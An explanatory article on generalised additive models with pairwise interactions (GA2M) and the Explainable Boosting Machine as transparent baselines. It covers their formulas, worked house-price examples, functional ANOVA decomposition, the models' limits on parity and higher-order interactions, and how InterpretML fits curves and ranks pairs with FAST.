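# Generalised additive models with pairwise interactions as a transparent baseline for prediction

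## What is an additive model with pairwise interactions?

A generalised additive model with pairwise interactions (GA2M) is a statistical model that predicts a quantity by adding up contributions that each depend on one or two inputs. Each one-input contribution can be plotted as a curve and each two-input contribution as a heat map. Together, these plots show the entire model, so a reader can work out its predictions by hand. Researchers at Cornell University and Microsoft introduced the GA2M in 2013, extending a class of models that statisticians had used since the 1980s. It suits fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, where people have to check what a model does before relying on it. It also serves as a baseline for evaluating models that people can't interpret directly.

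### Predicting from a table

The data come as a table. Each row is a case, such as a house or a patient. Most columns hold inputs (machine-learning papers call them features), and one column holds the target, the value to predict. The task is called regression if the target is a number, such as a price, and classification if it is a category, usually yes or no.

A flexible model can match the rows it was fitted to by memorising them, so analysts fit it on one part of the data, the training data, and measure its errors on the rest, the test data. The worked example in InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, a manual page for a Microsoft software package, uses census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The records have fourteen inputs, including age, education and weekly working hours, and a fifth of the rows are test data.

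### From straight lines to curves

The linear model multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products:

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and b₀ is a starting value. If x₁ is the number of rooms in a house, b₁ is the price of a room, and the second room costs exactly as much as the ninth. A generalised additive model (GAM) drops that restriction. It swaps every straight line for a curve whose shape comes from the data:

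g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Σ means "add up over all inputs", and E[y] is the expected target, the average target among cases with the same inputs. Each fᵢ is a shape function, the curve for one input. The link function g sets the scale on which the terms add up.

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, fitted such a model to 1,030 samples of concrete to predict compressive strength. Strength varied almost linearly with cement content but nonlinearly with water and age, so anyone who had read the slopes of a linear model as the effects of water and age would have been misled.

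Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the class in *Generalized Additive Models*, where they fix each curve so that it averages zero. The starting value b₀ then sets the overall level, and the height of a curve at some point shows how far that value of the input moves the total up or down. They added up one-input curves chiefly for a statistical reason, though this also made the model easier to read. Estimating a curve requires cases that are close on only one input, where data are plentiful. Predicting a house's price by averaging the prices of houses that resemble it on every input is harder when there are many inputs, because hardly any two houses are that similar and the average has to include dissimilar ones. However, a sum of one-input curves is systematically wrong wherever the true relationship is not additive.

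For a numerical target the link function is usually the identity, which changes nothing, and the curves add up directly to dollars. A probability needs more care, because a sum of curves can come out below 0 or above 1. Classification models therefore add their terms on the scale of log-odds:

g(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of one half has log-odds 0, smaller probabilities have negative log-odds, and the scale is unbounded in both directions. If the target is whether a house sells within a month, a starting score of −2 corresponds to a 12 per cent probability of sale. A good district adds 1.5 and an extra room adds 0.5, bringing the score to 0, which the inverse of the link function converts to 50 per cent. One further point would raise the probability to 73 per cent, whereas the same point added to the starting score would raise it from 12 per cent to only 27. Readers of the plots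 easily forget that the effect of a fixed log-odds contribution on the probability depends on the rest of the score.

Another reason Hastie and Tibshirani used the log-odds scale is that a change in the population's base rate alters only the constant b₀, not the curves. This is useful in medicine, where doctors often know the overall risk and want to know what modifies it.

### When the value of a room depends on the district

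A GAM for house prices adds the same amount for an extra room in every district. The example below uses four kinds of house to show what goes wrong when the value of an extra room depends on the district. The prices come from *Feature Interaction*, a textbook chapter that compares small and big houses. In this example, the big house has one more room than the small one.

| District | Rooms | Market A | Market B | Best GAM for market B |
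|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 3 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 125,000 |
| Bad | 4 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 275,000 |
| Good | 3 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 225,000 |
| Good | 4 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 375,000 |

In market A, the fourth room adds 100,000 and the good district adds 50,000, whatever the other input is. These are main effects, the parts of the prediction that depend on one input alone. Added to the starting value of 150,000, they reproduce all four prices. In market B, the fourth room adds 100,000 in the bad district but 200,000 in the good one. A GAM can't fit these prices exactly because it adds the same amount for the room in both districts. If the four kinds of house are equally common, the GAM with the smallest squared error is off by 25,000 on each.

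It lacks an interaction, the part of a function of several inputs that no sum of functions of fewer inputs can reproduce. By the working test in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), two inputs interact if the change in the prediction from altering one depends on the value of the other. In market B, the interaction is a further 100,000 added only to the price of the four-room house in the good district, which makes that price 150,000 + 100,000 + 50,000 + 100,000 = 400,000.

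A GA2M gives such effects terms of their own:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢⱼ is a pairwise term, a shape function of two inputs. The second sum usually covers only selected pairs, since 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues, in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013), limited interactions to two inputs because a function of two inputs can be drawn as a heat map.

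They also show that a formula's appearance is a poor guide to which inputs interact. In log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, only x₂ and x₃ interact. Although x₁ and x₃ are multiplied inside the logarithm, it splits into the sum 2 log x₁ + log x₃. Statisticians could model some interactions before 2013. Hastie and Tibshirani suggested fitting a curve to the product of two inputs, which works if the interaction depends only on that product. A pairwise term instead fits a surface over the two inputs without assuming its shape in advance.

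### Forests and boosted trees

The usual alternatives to a GA2M are built from decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the inputs (more than three rooms? good district?), and each path ends in a predicted value. One small tree is easy to read but rarely very accurate, so practitioners combine hundreds. *Ensembles*, a guide to the Python library scikit-learn, names random forests and gradient-boosted trees as the two most famous combinations.

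In a random forest, each tree is trained independently on a random sample of the training rows, usually with a random subset of inputs available at each split. The forest then averages the trees' predictions or takes their majority vote, which cancels out much of the noise in the individual trees. Gradient boosting instead builds small trees in sequence, often hundreds of them, and fits each new tree to the errors that remain. The final prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. According to scikit-learn, averaging reduces variance, while building in sequence aims to reduce bias. Boosted trees suit tabular data particularly well, and XGBoost and LightGBM are two common programs for fitting them.

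Both kinds of ensemble are black-box models. Each has a formula, but the number of rooms appears in many trees, always alongside other inputs, so nobody can read off what a room contributes. A model built from trees can still be transparent. The most widely used GA2M software also builds its terms from boosted trees, but it allows each tree only one input or one pair, so the trees that use only the number of rooms add up to a single curve.

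### Measuring accuracy

For regression the usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE). Take the error on each test row, square it, average the squares and take the square root:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (actual − predicted)² )

The GAM for market B misses each house by 25,000, so its RMSE is 25,000. A model that predicted three of the houses perfectly and missed the fourth by 50,000 would have the same RMSE, because squaring gives large errors more weight, although its average miss, the mean absolute error (MAE), is only half as large. Whether large errors should get more weight is an old argument, and Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, notes that much confusion persists over which measure to use.

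The standard measure for classification is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. In the census example the GA2M reaches 0.931, so it scores a person who earns above the threshold higher than one who does not about 93 times in 100. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every log-odds score would make the predicted probabilities more extreme but leave the AUC unchanged, so a high AUC is not evidence that 20 per cent of cases with a predicted risk of 20 per cent are positive. Some studies instead report the error rate, which is the share of test cases that the model puts in the wrong class.

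### From smooth curves to the Explainable Boosting Machine

Hastie and Tibshirani fitted their GAM to data on 306 patients who had surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital. They modelled the log-odds of surviving five years as a sum of curves for age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes, and found that a straight line for age did not fit. Their book *Generalized additive models* (1990) followed four years later. GAMs in this tradition use smooth curves.

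Lou, Caruana and Gehrke brought generalised additive models (GAMs) into machine learning with a 2012 comparison on twelve datasets. They compared GAMs that use smooth curves with GAMs whose curves are built from many small trees. With the error of a standard smooth GAM set to 1, linear and logistic regression averaged 1.45, the best tree-built GAM 0.95 and random forests 0.84. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed most of the gap between linear models and random forests. Lou and colleagues attributed the rest to interactions, and the GA2M paper tested that explanation the following year by adding pairwise terms.

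In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the method to predict pneumonia risk from hospital records. In *InterpretML* (2019), Nori, Jenkins and colleagues released a general-purpose software package of the same name, together with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a fast version of the GA2M. A fitted EBM is a set of lookup tables. To predict, the program looks up one number per term, adds the numbers and converts the total with the inverse of the link function. InterpretML includes pairwise terms by default, so an EBM fitted without special settings is normally a GA2M. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) still treats the EBM as a leading example of a readable model and works on refining it.

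### What makes a baseline transparent

A baseline is a model whose score we use to judge the score of a more complicated one. A transparent baseline is a model that a person can inspect in full, and a more complex model should have to beat its accuracy before anyone gives up the ability to inspect. The choice of baseline matters a good deal, as two datasets from the 2013 paper show. One covers house prices in California, and the other is for classifying images of letters by whether the letter comes from the first or second half of the alphabet.

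| Model | California house prices (RMSE) | Letters (error rate, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 7.28 | 27.54 |
| GAM | 5.76 | 17.84 |
| GA2M | 5.00 | 8.62 |
| Random forest | 4.90 | 6.16 |

On house prices, the forest's error is a third lower than linear regression's but only 2 per cent lower than the GA2M's, a difference far smaller than the spread that Lou and colleagues report around each figure. The GA2M therefore achieves nearly all of the forest's improvement over linear regression in a form that people can read. On the letters data, however, the forest makes over a quarter fewer errors than the GA2M, so a user who cares about those errors has a reason to prefer it.

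"Transparent" describes the model itself. Nori and colleagues distinguish glassbox models, which are readable by construction, from methods that produce explanations for an existing black box. A GA2M is a glassbox model because its plots show the whole model, and the prediction is the sum of the values on them. Even so, a GA2M can have too many plots to read in practice. For the letters, Lou and colleagues included every pair of the 16 inputs, which gives 16 curves and 120 heat maps. All of them can be inspected, but there are surely more than most people would look through.

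## What can such a model express, and what can it not?

On the letters data, the random forest made fewer errors than a GA2M that included every pair of inputs, so adding pairwise terms could not have closed the gap. No GA2M includes interactions among three or more inputs. How much error this adds depends on the function behind the data and can be calculated by a standard method.

### Splitting a function by order

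The functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") splits a function of n inputs into a constant, n main effects, a part for each pair, a part for each trio, and so on up to a single part that involves every input:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

A GAM keeps the constant and the main effects, while a GA2M also keeps the pairwise parts but drops the higher-order ones. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs, for which every part can be calculated from averages. The constant is the average of the function. The main effect of x₁ at a given value is the function's average over all cases with that value, minus the constant. The pairwise part for x₁ and x₂ is the average over all cases with given values of both, minus the constant and the two main effects. Higher-order parts follow the same pattern.

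In market B from the house-price example, the four prices average 250,000. Three-room houses average 175,000 and four-room houses 325,000, so the main effect of rooms is 75,000 down or up. The main effect of the district is 50,000 down or up. Adding these effects to the overall average gives the predictions of the best GAM. The interaction is the difference between the actual prices and these predictions. It adds 25,000 for the small house in the bad district and the big house in the good one, and subtracts 25,000 for the other two. The earlier description, a bonus of 100,000 for one kind of house, gives the same four prices, but in the functional ANOVA the interaction contains only what main effects can't express.

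*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with logical rules. Once decomposed, "both inputs are yes" and "at least one input is yes" have identical main effects, and their interactions are the same chequered pattern with opposite signs, even though the rules look like different kinds of interaction. The paper calls the conversion of a fitted model into this decomposed form purification.

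When the inputs are independent, the parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the whole function, as Agrawal and Broderick (2021) set out in *The SKIM-FA Kernel*. For market B, with prices in thousands, the total variance is 75² + 50² + 25² = 8,750. The interaction accounts for 625 of this, or 7 per cent. The square root of 625 is 25, so the GAM's RMSE is 25,000.

Real inputs are usually correlated. Main effects can then be correlated with one another, and the variances of the terms no longer sum to the total variance. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit form of the decomposition for correlated inputs, provided that every combination of input values within the range can occur.

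The split also depends on where the data lie. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2020), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that a product x₁x₂ is a pure interaction only if the two inputs are uncorrelated and average zero. If both are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, a GAM captures none of the product. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the product splits like this:

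x₁x₂ = ¼ + ½(x₁ − ½) + ½(x₂ − ½) + (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)

Only the last term is an interaction, and it accounts for a seventh of the variance. A GAM can therefore capture most of the same formula or little to none of it, depending on the range of the data.

### Rules with several conditions, and parity

Suppose that a target equals 1 when all of k yes/no inputs are "yes" and 0 otherwise, and that each input is an independent toss of a fair coin. Let sᵢ be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The rule is then a product that can be multiplied out:

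f = ½(1 + s₁) × ½(1 + s₂) × … × ½(1 + sₖ) = (1/2ᵏ)(1 + Σ sᵢ + Σ sᵢsⱼ + … + s₁s₂…sₖ)

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) show in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* that, for inputs of this kind, the functional ANOVA is an expansion in exactly these products. The 2ᵏ − 1 products besides the constant all have the same coefficient and the same variance, so each accounts for an equal share of the total variance. The share at order j is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of k, divided by 2ᵏ − 1.

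| Conditions (k) | Variance a GAM captures | Variance a GA2M captures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 (67%) | all |
| 3 | 3/7 (43%) | 6/7 (86%) |
| 4 | 4/15 (27%) | 10/15 (67%) |
| 5 | 5/31 (16%) | 15/31 (48%) |
| 10 | 10/1,023 (1%) | 55/1,023 (5%) |

With three conditions, the best GA2M predicts 7/8 when all inputs are "yes" and either 1/8 or −1/8 for the other seven combinations. An error of 1/8 everywhere is tolerable for many purposes, but with ten conditions the model is almost useless.

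Parity, which is whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd, is harder still. With three inputs, it consists of the single product s₁s₂s₃, so all of its variance is at order three and a GA2M captures none of it. Whatever the values of two inputs, the third makes the count odd half the time, so the best-fitting GA2M predicts one half for every row and all its plots are flat. A GAM fails in the same way on the parity of two inputs, which a GA2M represents exactly with one heat map.

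Models fitted to real tabular data are much closer to additive than either example. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues trained boosted trees and a neural network on six standard datasets, then approximated each black box by main effects alone or by main effects plus pairs. The approximations recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the variance in the black boxes' output. On the census income data, main effects alone recovered 91 per cent for the boosted trees and 94 per cent for the network. The unrecovered variance overstates the role of higher-order interactions, because the approximation is itself crude. On California house prices, it recovered only 89 per cent of the variance in the output of an EBM, which contains nothing beyond pairs. These figures describe fitted models, which may lack some real interactions and contain some spurious ones.

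### Interaction depends on the scale

Taking the logarithm of the product x₁x₂ removes its interaction, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. A GAM with a logarithmic link function can therefore represent the product of two positive inputs exactly, which a GAM with the identity link can't do. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues checked this on the blended target (1 − λ) log(x₁x₂) + λx₁x₂. Their decomposition contained no interaction at λ = 0. At every other λ it contained the same interaction pattern, which grew stronger as λ approached 1.

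Taking logarithms can also create an interaction. In market A, the fourth room adds 100,000 to the price in both districts, so the prices are additive. That is an increase of 67 per cent in the bad district and 50 per cent in the good one, so the logarithms of the prices are not additive. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives a general version of this from epidemiology. If two factors both cause an outcome, the size of one factor's effect varies with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

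Classification models add their terms in log-odds, so even a GAM has interactions on the probability scale, as *Non-significant p-values?* points out. A claim that two inputs do not interact is therefore incomplete without the scale. For geneticists searching for interacting genes, *Discovering Genetic Interactions in Large-Scale Association Studies by Stage-wise Likelihood Ratio Tests* describes a strict test that accepts an interaction only if it is significant under every link function in a chosen set.

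The shares in the table apply to a model that adds its terms directly on the scale of the target. A classification GAM adds them on the log-odds scale, where it can reproduce the rule with k conditions almost perfectly without any pairwise terms. With five inputs, for example, it can start from a score of −90 and add 20 for each "yes". Four "yes" inputs then give a score of −10, or a probability of 0.005 per cent, and five give +10, or 99.995 per cent.

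This works only because the outcome is practically certain on both sides of the rule. Suppose instead that the risk is 50 per cent when all five inputs are "yes" and 10 per cent otherwise. The log-odds are then 0 for that combination and −2.2 for the other 31. The score must match this five-way pattern, which neither a GAM nor a GA2M can represent exactly.

Whatever its link function, a GA2M cannot represent the parity of three or more yes/no inputs. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* gives a new proof of a 1968 result by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that any polynomial whose sign matches the parity of n such inputs must have degree at least n. The terms of a GA2M on these inputs add up to a polynomial of degree at most two.

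With three yes/no inputs, such a model cannot separate the combinations with an odd number of yeses from those with an even number. Each heat map cell, such as "first input yes, second input no", covers one odd and one even combination, so it adds the same amount to the total score of each group. Each value on a curve covers two odd and two even combinations, so it also adds equally to both totals. The four odd combinations therefore have the same total score as the four even ones, and no threshold can separate them.

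### Why fewer terms can predict better

A GA2M can predict better than a more flexible model even when the true relationship contains higher-order interactions. Apart from noise in the target, prediction error comes from bias, which would remain even with unlimited data because the best model of the chosen form is still wrong, and variance, which comes from fitting to one particular sample. Leaving out the higher-order interactions adds bias but reduces variance. Lou and colleagues suggested that this trade-off explains why their GA2Ms came close to the full-complexity models and sometimes beat them.

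The error from estimating an interaction grows quickly with its order, as a rough calculation shows. If each input is divided into ten ranges, a main effect has 9 free values (its average is fixed at zero), a pairwise part has 81 and a three-way part has 729. With independent inputs and ordinary least squares, estimating a part with m free values from n rows adds about σ²m/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. Including the part improves predictions only if its own variance is larger than that. The threshold for a three-way part is therefore nine times that for a pairwise part and 81 times that for a main effect. Smoothing and more data both lower these thresholds, so the case for stopping at pairs is strongest on small datasets.

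The number of coefficients also grows as a model includes interactions among more inputs. In the approximation by Ferrere and colleagues, which uses up to ten polynomials per input, a model of eight inputs has 2,881 coefficients if it stops at pairs. Including all the trios would add another 56,000, more than twice the number of rows in the California housing dataset (20,640).

Lengerich, Xing and Caruana trained neural networks on 1,500 synthetic rows with 25 random inputs and a target of pure noise. The networks still learned interactions, all of them spurious. As a remedy, the researchers studied dropout, which sets inputs or internal units to zero at random during training. If each input is zeroed with probability p, an interaction of k inputs survives with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so dropout weakens high-order interactions the most. It therefore favours low-order functions, the only kind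 a GA2M can express. Dropout is unhelpful when the interactions are real. On data about bicycle hire in New York, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles, the best dropout rate was zero.

Theory supports the same conclusion. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, analyse a variant of the EBM that uses a moving average of trees instead of their sum. When the target is a GAM with p inputs and curves of limited steepness, the variant's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to p·n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples. This is the best rate any method can achieve. For an unrestricted function of d inputs with the same limit on steepness, the best possible rate is n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the error therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data for the GAM, but 64 times as much for an unrestricted function of ten inputs.

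### When the inputs set the limit

A table with p inputs has p(p − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, which is 499,500 for a thousand inputs and about half a trillion for a million. Lou and colleagues therefore designed their method for problems with up to thousands of inputs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) warns that the number of plots to inspect can grow just as fast as the number of pairs. Even without pairs, an EBM has a curve for every input, useful or not, so a table with 300 inputs produces at least 300 plots.

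Tree-based terms also cannot continue a trend beyond the range of the training data. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies EBMs to satellite images of storm clouds, describes an EBM's lookup tables as step functions. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* gives the example of an input with the values 7, 8 and 9. The program cuts it at 7.5 and 8.5, and the outermost ranges have no outer edge, so a value of 900 contributes exactly as much as a value of 9. Similarly, if no house in the training data has more than five rooms, a sixth room adds nothing to the predicted price. Random forests and ordinary boosted trees flatten out in the same way, whereas a linear model continues its straight line. Neither behaviour is reliable without outside knowledge of what happens beyond the data.

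Additive models are poorly suited to raw images, sound and text, because a single pixel or word carries little meaning. One dark pixel is hardly evidence that a picture shows a cat, and the cat's position varies between pictures. Even a 28 by 28 pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and recognising a shape takes many pixels at once. Programs also have to convert images and text into vectors to process them, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that people find these vectors harder to interpret than the originals.

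With text, the model usually has one input per word, which records whether the word occurs. To handle phrases such as "not good", the analyst adds whole phrases as inputs. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022) states that models with all three-word phrases tend to overfit and learn nothing about phrases absent from the training data.

What a GA2M can express depends on the columns in the table, so adding columns, such as ones for phrases, can let it express more. It can't represent the parity of twenty yes/no inputs from those inputs alone, but if somebody adds a column that counts the "yes" answers, a single zigzag curve represents the parity exactly. Body mass index similarly combines height and weight into one input. The knowledge of which column to add has to come from outside the model.

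### One curve for each region

A proposal from 2026 goes beyond pairs without drawing any surfaces. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces the conditionally additive local model (CALM), in which an input can have several curves and the other inputs determine which one applies:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ,ᵣ(xᵢ), where the region r depends on the inputs other than xᵢ

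Each input has a small decision tree that defines its regions. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the working-day curve adds 246 rentals and the day-off curve subtracts 122. If the tree also splits on the year, the hour can have a separate curve for working days in the second year, which is an interaction of three inputs. In general, a tree with up to d splits in a row gives an input at most 2ᵈ curves and captures interactions of up to d + 1 inputs.

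Three artificial datasets show how this differs from a GA2M. Each has 1,000 rows and three independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The scores are the share of variance each model explains on test data. The trees in the CALM are at most two splits deep.

| Interaction in the target | GAM | GA2M | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of x₂ selects the curve for x₃ | 0.731 | 0.979 | 0.991 |
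| The signs of x₁ and x₂ together select the curve for x₃ | 0.476 | 0.711 | 0.990 |
| A function of x₂ multiplied by a function of x₃ | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.958 |

Neither a GA2M nor a CALM can express everything the other can. A GA2M cannot express the second target because the choice of curve depends on two inputs besides x₃. The third target slightly favours the GA2M because the effect of x₂ changes gradually with x₃. A heat map can follow that change, while the CALM has to approximate it by cutting x₃ into four ranges with a separate curve for x₂ in each.

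The regions also create jumps that are easy to overlook. In the bicycle model, temperature has one curve for hours up to 6 am and another from 7 am. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore also changes the contribution of temperature, but the curve for the hour doesn't include that change. This change and a similar one for the year together add between 36 and 334 rentals. A dotted line marks the jump in the plots.

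A model may fail to learn a function that it can represent. A CALM could represent three-way parity exactly, with one curve for x₃ in each of the four combinations of x₁ and x₂. But its training procedure grows each tree one split at a time and keeps a split only if it makes the input's effect more uniform within the resulting regions. For parity, knowing x₁ alone is not enough to determine which way x₃ moves the target, so the procedure would stop before splitting on x₂.

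## How is the model fitted, and how are the pairs chosen?

Fitting a GA2M often requires finding the useful pairs among thousands of candidates. The usual procedure, which the EBM follows, is to fit all the one-input curves first, rank the pairs with a quick test, and then fit surfaces for the top-ranked pairs.

### Fitting the curves

The program first divides the range of each input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of rows. A curve is then a list with one number per bin. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins, so that one byte could store each value, and found that the loss of detail rarely hurt accuracy.

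The program fits the curves by cyclic boosting. They all start at zero, so every row initially gets the same prediction. The program takes one input and fits a tiny tree, usually with a single cut, to the residuals, which are the differences between the targets and the current predictions. It multiplies the tree's values by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the results to the curve for that input. Then it updates the residuals and moves on to the next input, returning to the first after the last.

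In market A from the house-price example, the four kinds of house are equally common, and the starting prediction is the average price, 225,000. Three-room houses cost 50,000 less than that on average and four-room houses 50,000 more. With a learning rate of 0.04, the first tree moves the curve for rooms by 2,000 in each direction. The next tree moves the curve for the district by 1,000 of the required 25,000. The second tree for rooms has 48,000 left to fit, so it moves the curve by 1,920. After 100 rounds, the curve for rooms is still about 840 short of its final height.

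Such small steps matter when inputs are correlated. Suppose that a table contains the number of rooms twice by accident. With a learning rate of 1, the model would assign the entire effect to whichever column came first. With a rate of 0.04, it assigns 4 per cent of the remaining effect to each column in turn, and the two end up with 51 and 49 per cent. The order of the inputs therefore hardly matters. However, small steps also require many iterations, up to ten thousand according to Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*.

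Current versions of the software depart from this scheme. The February 2024 release turned on two additions by default, according to InterpretML's manual page *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*. The first is a set of initial smoothing rounds, in which the trees cut at random points to give each curve a smooth basic shape before the program looks for the best cuts. The second is greedy boosting, which picks the input with the largest estimated improvement instead of cycling through the inputs. The program takes ten greedy steps for every cyclic step. After the smoothing rounds, the cyclic steps by default only update the estimates of how much each input could help, without changing the model.

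Descriptions of the EBM as purely cyclic, including the one in InterpretML's overview, are therefore out of date for models with default settings. According to InterpretML, the additions can change the curves, and users can switch the greedy steps off. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared cyclic EBMs with a fully greedy version, both without pairs, on ten classification datasets. The average AUC was 0.866 for the cyclic version and 0.862 for the greedy one, which concentrated its effects on fewer inputs. The paper did not test InterpretML's current mixture of cyclic and greedy steps, but that mixture seems likely to concentrate effects in the same way.

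Boosting would eventually fit the noise in the training data, so the program sets aside 15 per cent of the training rows and stops once the error on them has not improved for 100 rounds. It fits the model 14 times, with different rows set aside each time, and averages the results. The average of 14 lookup tables is another lookup table, so the final model is as readable as a single fit. The spread among the 14 versions gives the error bars on the plots. Averaging also cancels some of the overfitting in the individual fits, so InterpretML suggests that letting each one overfit slightly can improve the final model.

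InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* gives the current defaults:

| Setting | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum bins per input, for curves | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Maximum bins per input, for pairs | 64 | 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| Smoothing rounds, for curves | 75 | 500 |
| Maximum rounds | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fits averaged | 14 | 14 |
| Number of pairs | 3 × number of inputs | 5 × number of inputs |

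### Fitting the pairs on what is left

Once the curves are complete, the program freezes them and fits the pairwise terms to the residuals. Lou and colleagues first considered a more thorough procedure that would add the best pair, refit the whole model, rank the remaining pairs again on the new residuals, and repeat until accuracy stopped improving. This takes too long on a large table, because each addition requires a full refit and a new surface for every remaining candidate. So they settled for ranking the pairs once, right after fitting the curves, and fitting the top K together.

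The surfaces need a special kind of tree because an ordinary tree chooses its cuts one at a time. Once the curves are fitted, no further cut on a single input reduces the error much, so an ordinary tree's first cut would be practically random. The CALM fails on parity for the same reason. Lou and colleagues avoid this problem by evaluating three cuts together. For each possible cut on one input, the program finds the best cut on the other input separately for each side. It then repeats the search with the inputs swapped and keeps the better result.

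InterpretML's *Custom Interactions* runs the stages as separate pieces of code on the census data. The code fits the curves, scores all 91 pairs of the 14 inputs on the residuals, and fits the top ten. Interactions evidently contribute very little on this dataset. Test error, measured by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities most heavily, is 0.2723 with curves alone. Ten pairs reduce it to 0.2718, or to 0.2717 if the program runs the same stages automatically, and ten three-way terms reduce it further to 0.2715.

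### How FAST ranks the pairs

With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and fitting a full surface to each one just to rank them would waste computation. FAST, the ranking algorithm in the 2013 paper, fits a much cruder model to each pair. It makes one cut on each input, which divides the rows into four quadrants, and predicts the mean residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), the sum of the squared errors. It then ranks the pairs from lowest RSS to highest.

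Suppose that 100 rows fall evenly into the four quadrants, with these mean residuals:

| | x₂ low | x₂ high |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ low | +1 | −1 |
| x₁ high | −1 | +1 |

This is the pattern that the best GAM leaves behind in market B. The mean residual is zero for low x₁, for high x₁, and likewise for x₂, so neither cut on its own improves the predictions. Together, the two cuts reduce the RSS by

Σ (rows in quadrant) × (mean residual)² = 25 × 1² + 25 × (−1)² + 25 × (−1)² + 25 × 1² = 100

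If the means have the same signs but are only 0.2 in size, the reduction is 4 × 25 × 0.04 = 4, so an interaction a fifth as strong gets a twenty-fifth of the score.

Noise can easily hide such a weak interaction, so ranking weak interactions reliably takes a lot of data. If the residuals are pure noise with variance 1, the mean of 25 of them typically differs from zero by about 0.2, so a pair with no interaction would also reduce the RSS by about 4. With 2,500 rows in each quadrant, true means of 0.2 would reduce it by 400, while noise would still contribute only about 4. FAST also keeps the best of many combinations of cuts, which gives noise more chances to look like an interaction.

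FAST saves time by avoiding repeated passes through the rows. With 64 bins per input there are 3,969 combinations of cuts, and checking each one directly on 20,000 rows would take about 79 million row visits for a single pair. FAST instead goes through the rows once and records the number of rows and the sum of their residuals in each of the 64 × 64 cells. It then computes running totals, so that one entry gives the sum for the whole low–low quadrant at any combination of cuts.

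The sums for the other three quadrants follow by subtraction. In the example, the residuals in the low–low quadrant add up to +25. The residuals for all rows with low x₁ add up to 0, so those in the low–high quadrant must add up to −25. The same argument for x₂ gives −25 for high–low, and the overall total of 0 leaves +25 for high–high. The row counts are found in the same way. Each trial then takes a small, fixed number of operations, regardless of the number of rows. The time per pair is O(N + b²), so it grows in proportion to the number of rows N plus the square of the number of bins b.

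Four quadrants are a coarse summary, so an interaction that alternates rapidly, like a fine chequerboard, mostly averages out within them. The software still found one such pair in InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs*, a demonstration on 50,000 synthetic rows, where the effect flips between odd and even values of a whole-number input. A cut beside the lowest value isolates a single whole number, which is probably enough to reveal part of the pattern.

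InterpretML has used hessians to rank pairs since February 2024, a change from the 2013 scoring, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, which reposts the release notes. A hessian is a second derivative of the error measure. For a yes/no target, it equals p(1 − p) for a row with predicted probability p, so it reflects how much a step in log-odds would change that row's probability.

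### Tests against other detectors

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on a synthetic function of ten inputs in which 11 of the 45 pairs interact. Given 10,000 points, FAST ranked ten of the true pairs first but placed the eleventh, x₈ and x₁₀, below a false pair. That interaction is weak, and earlier researchers working with 5,000 points had not counted any pair involving x₈ as an interaction.

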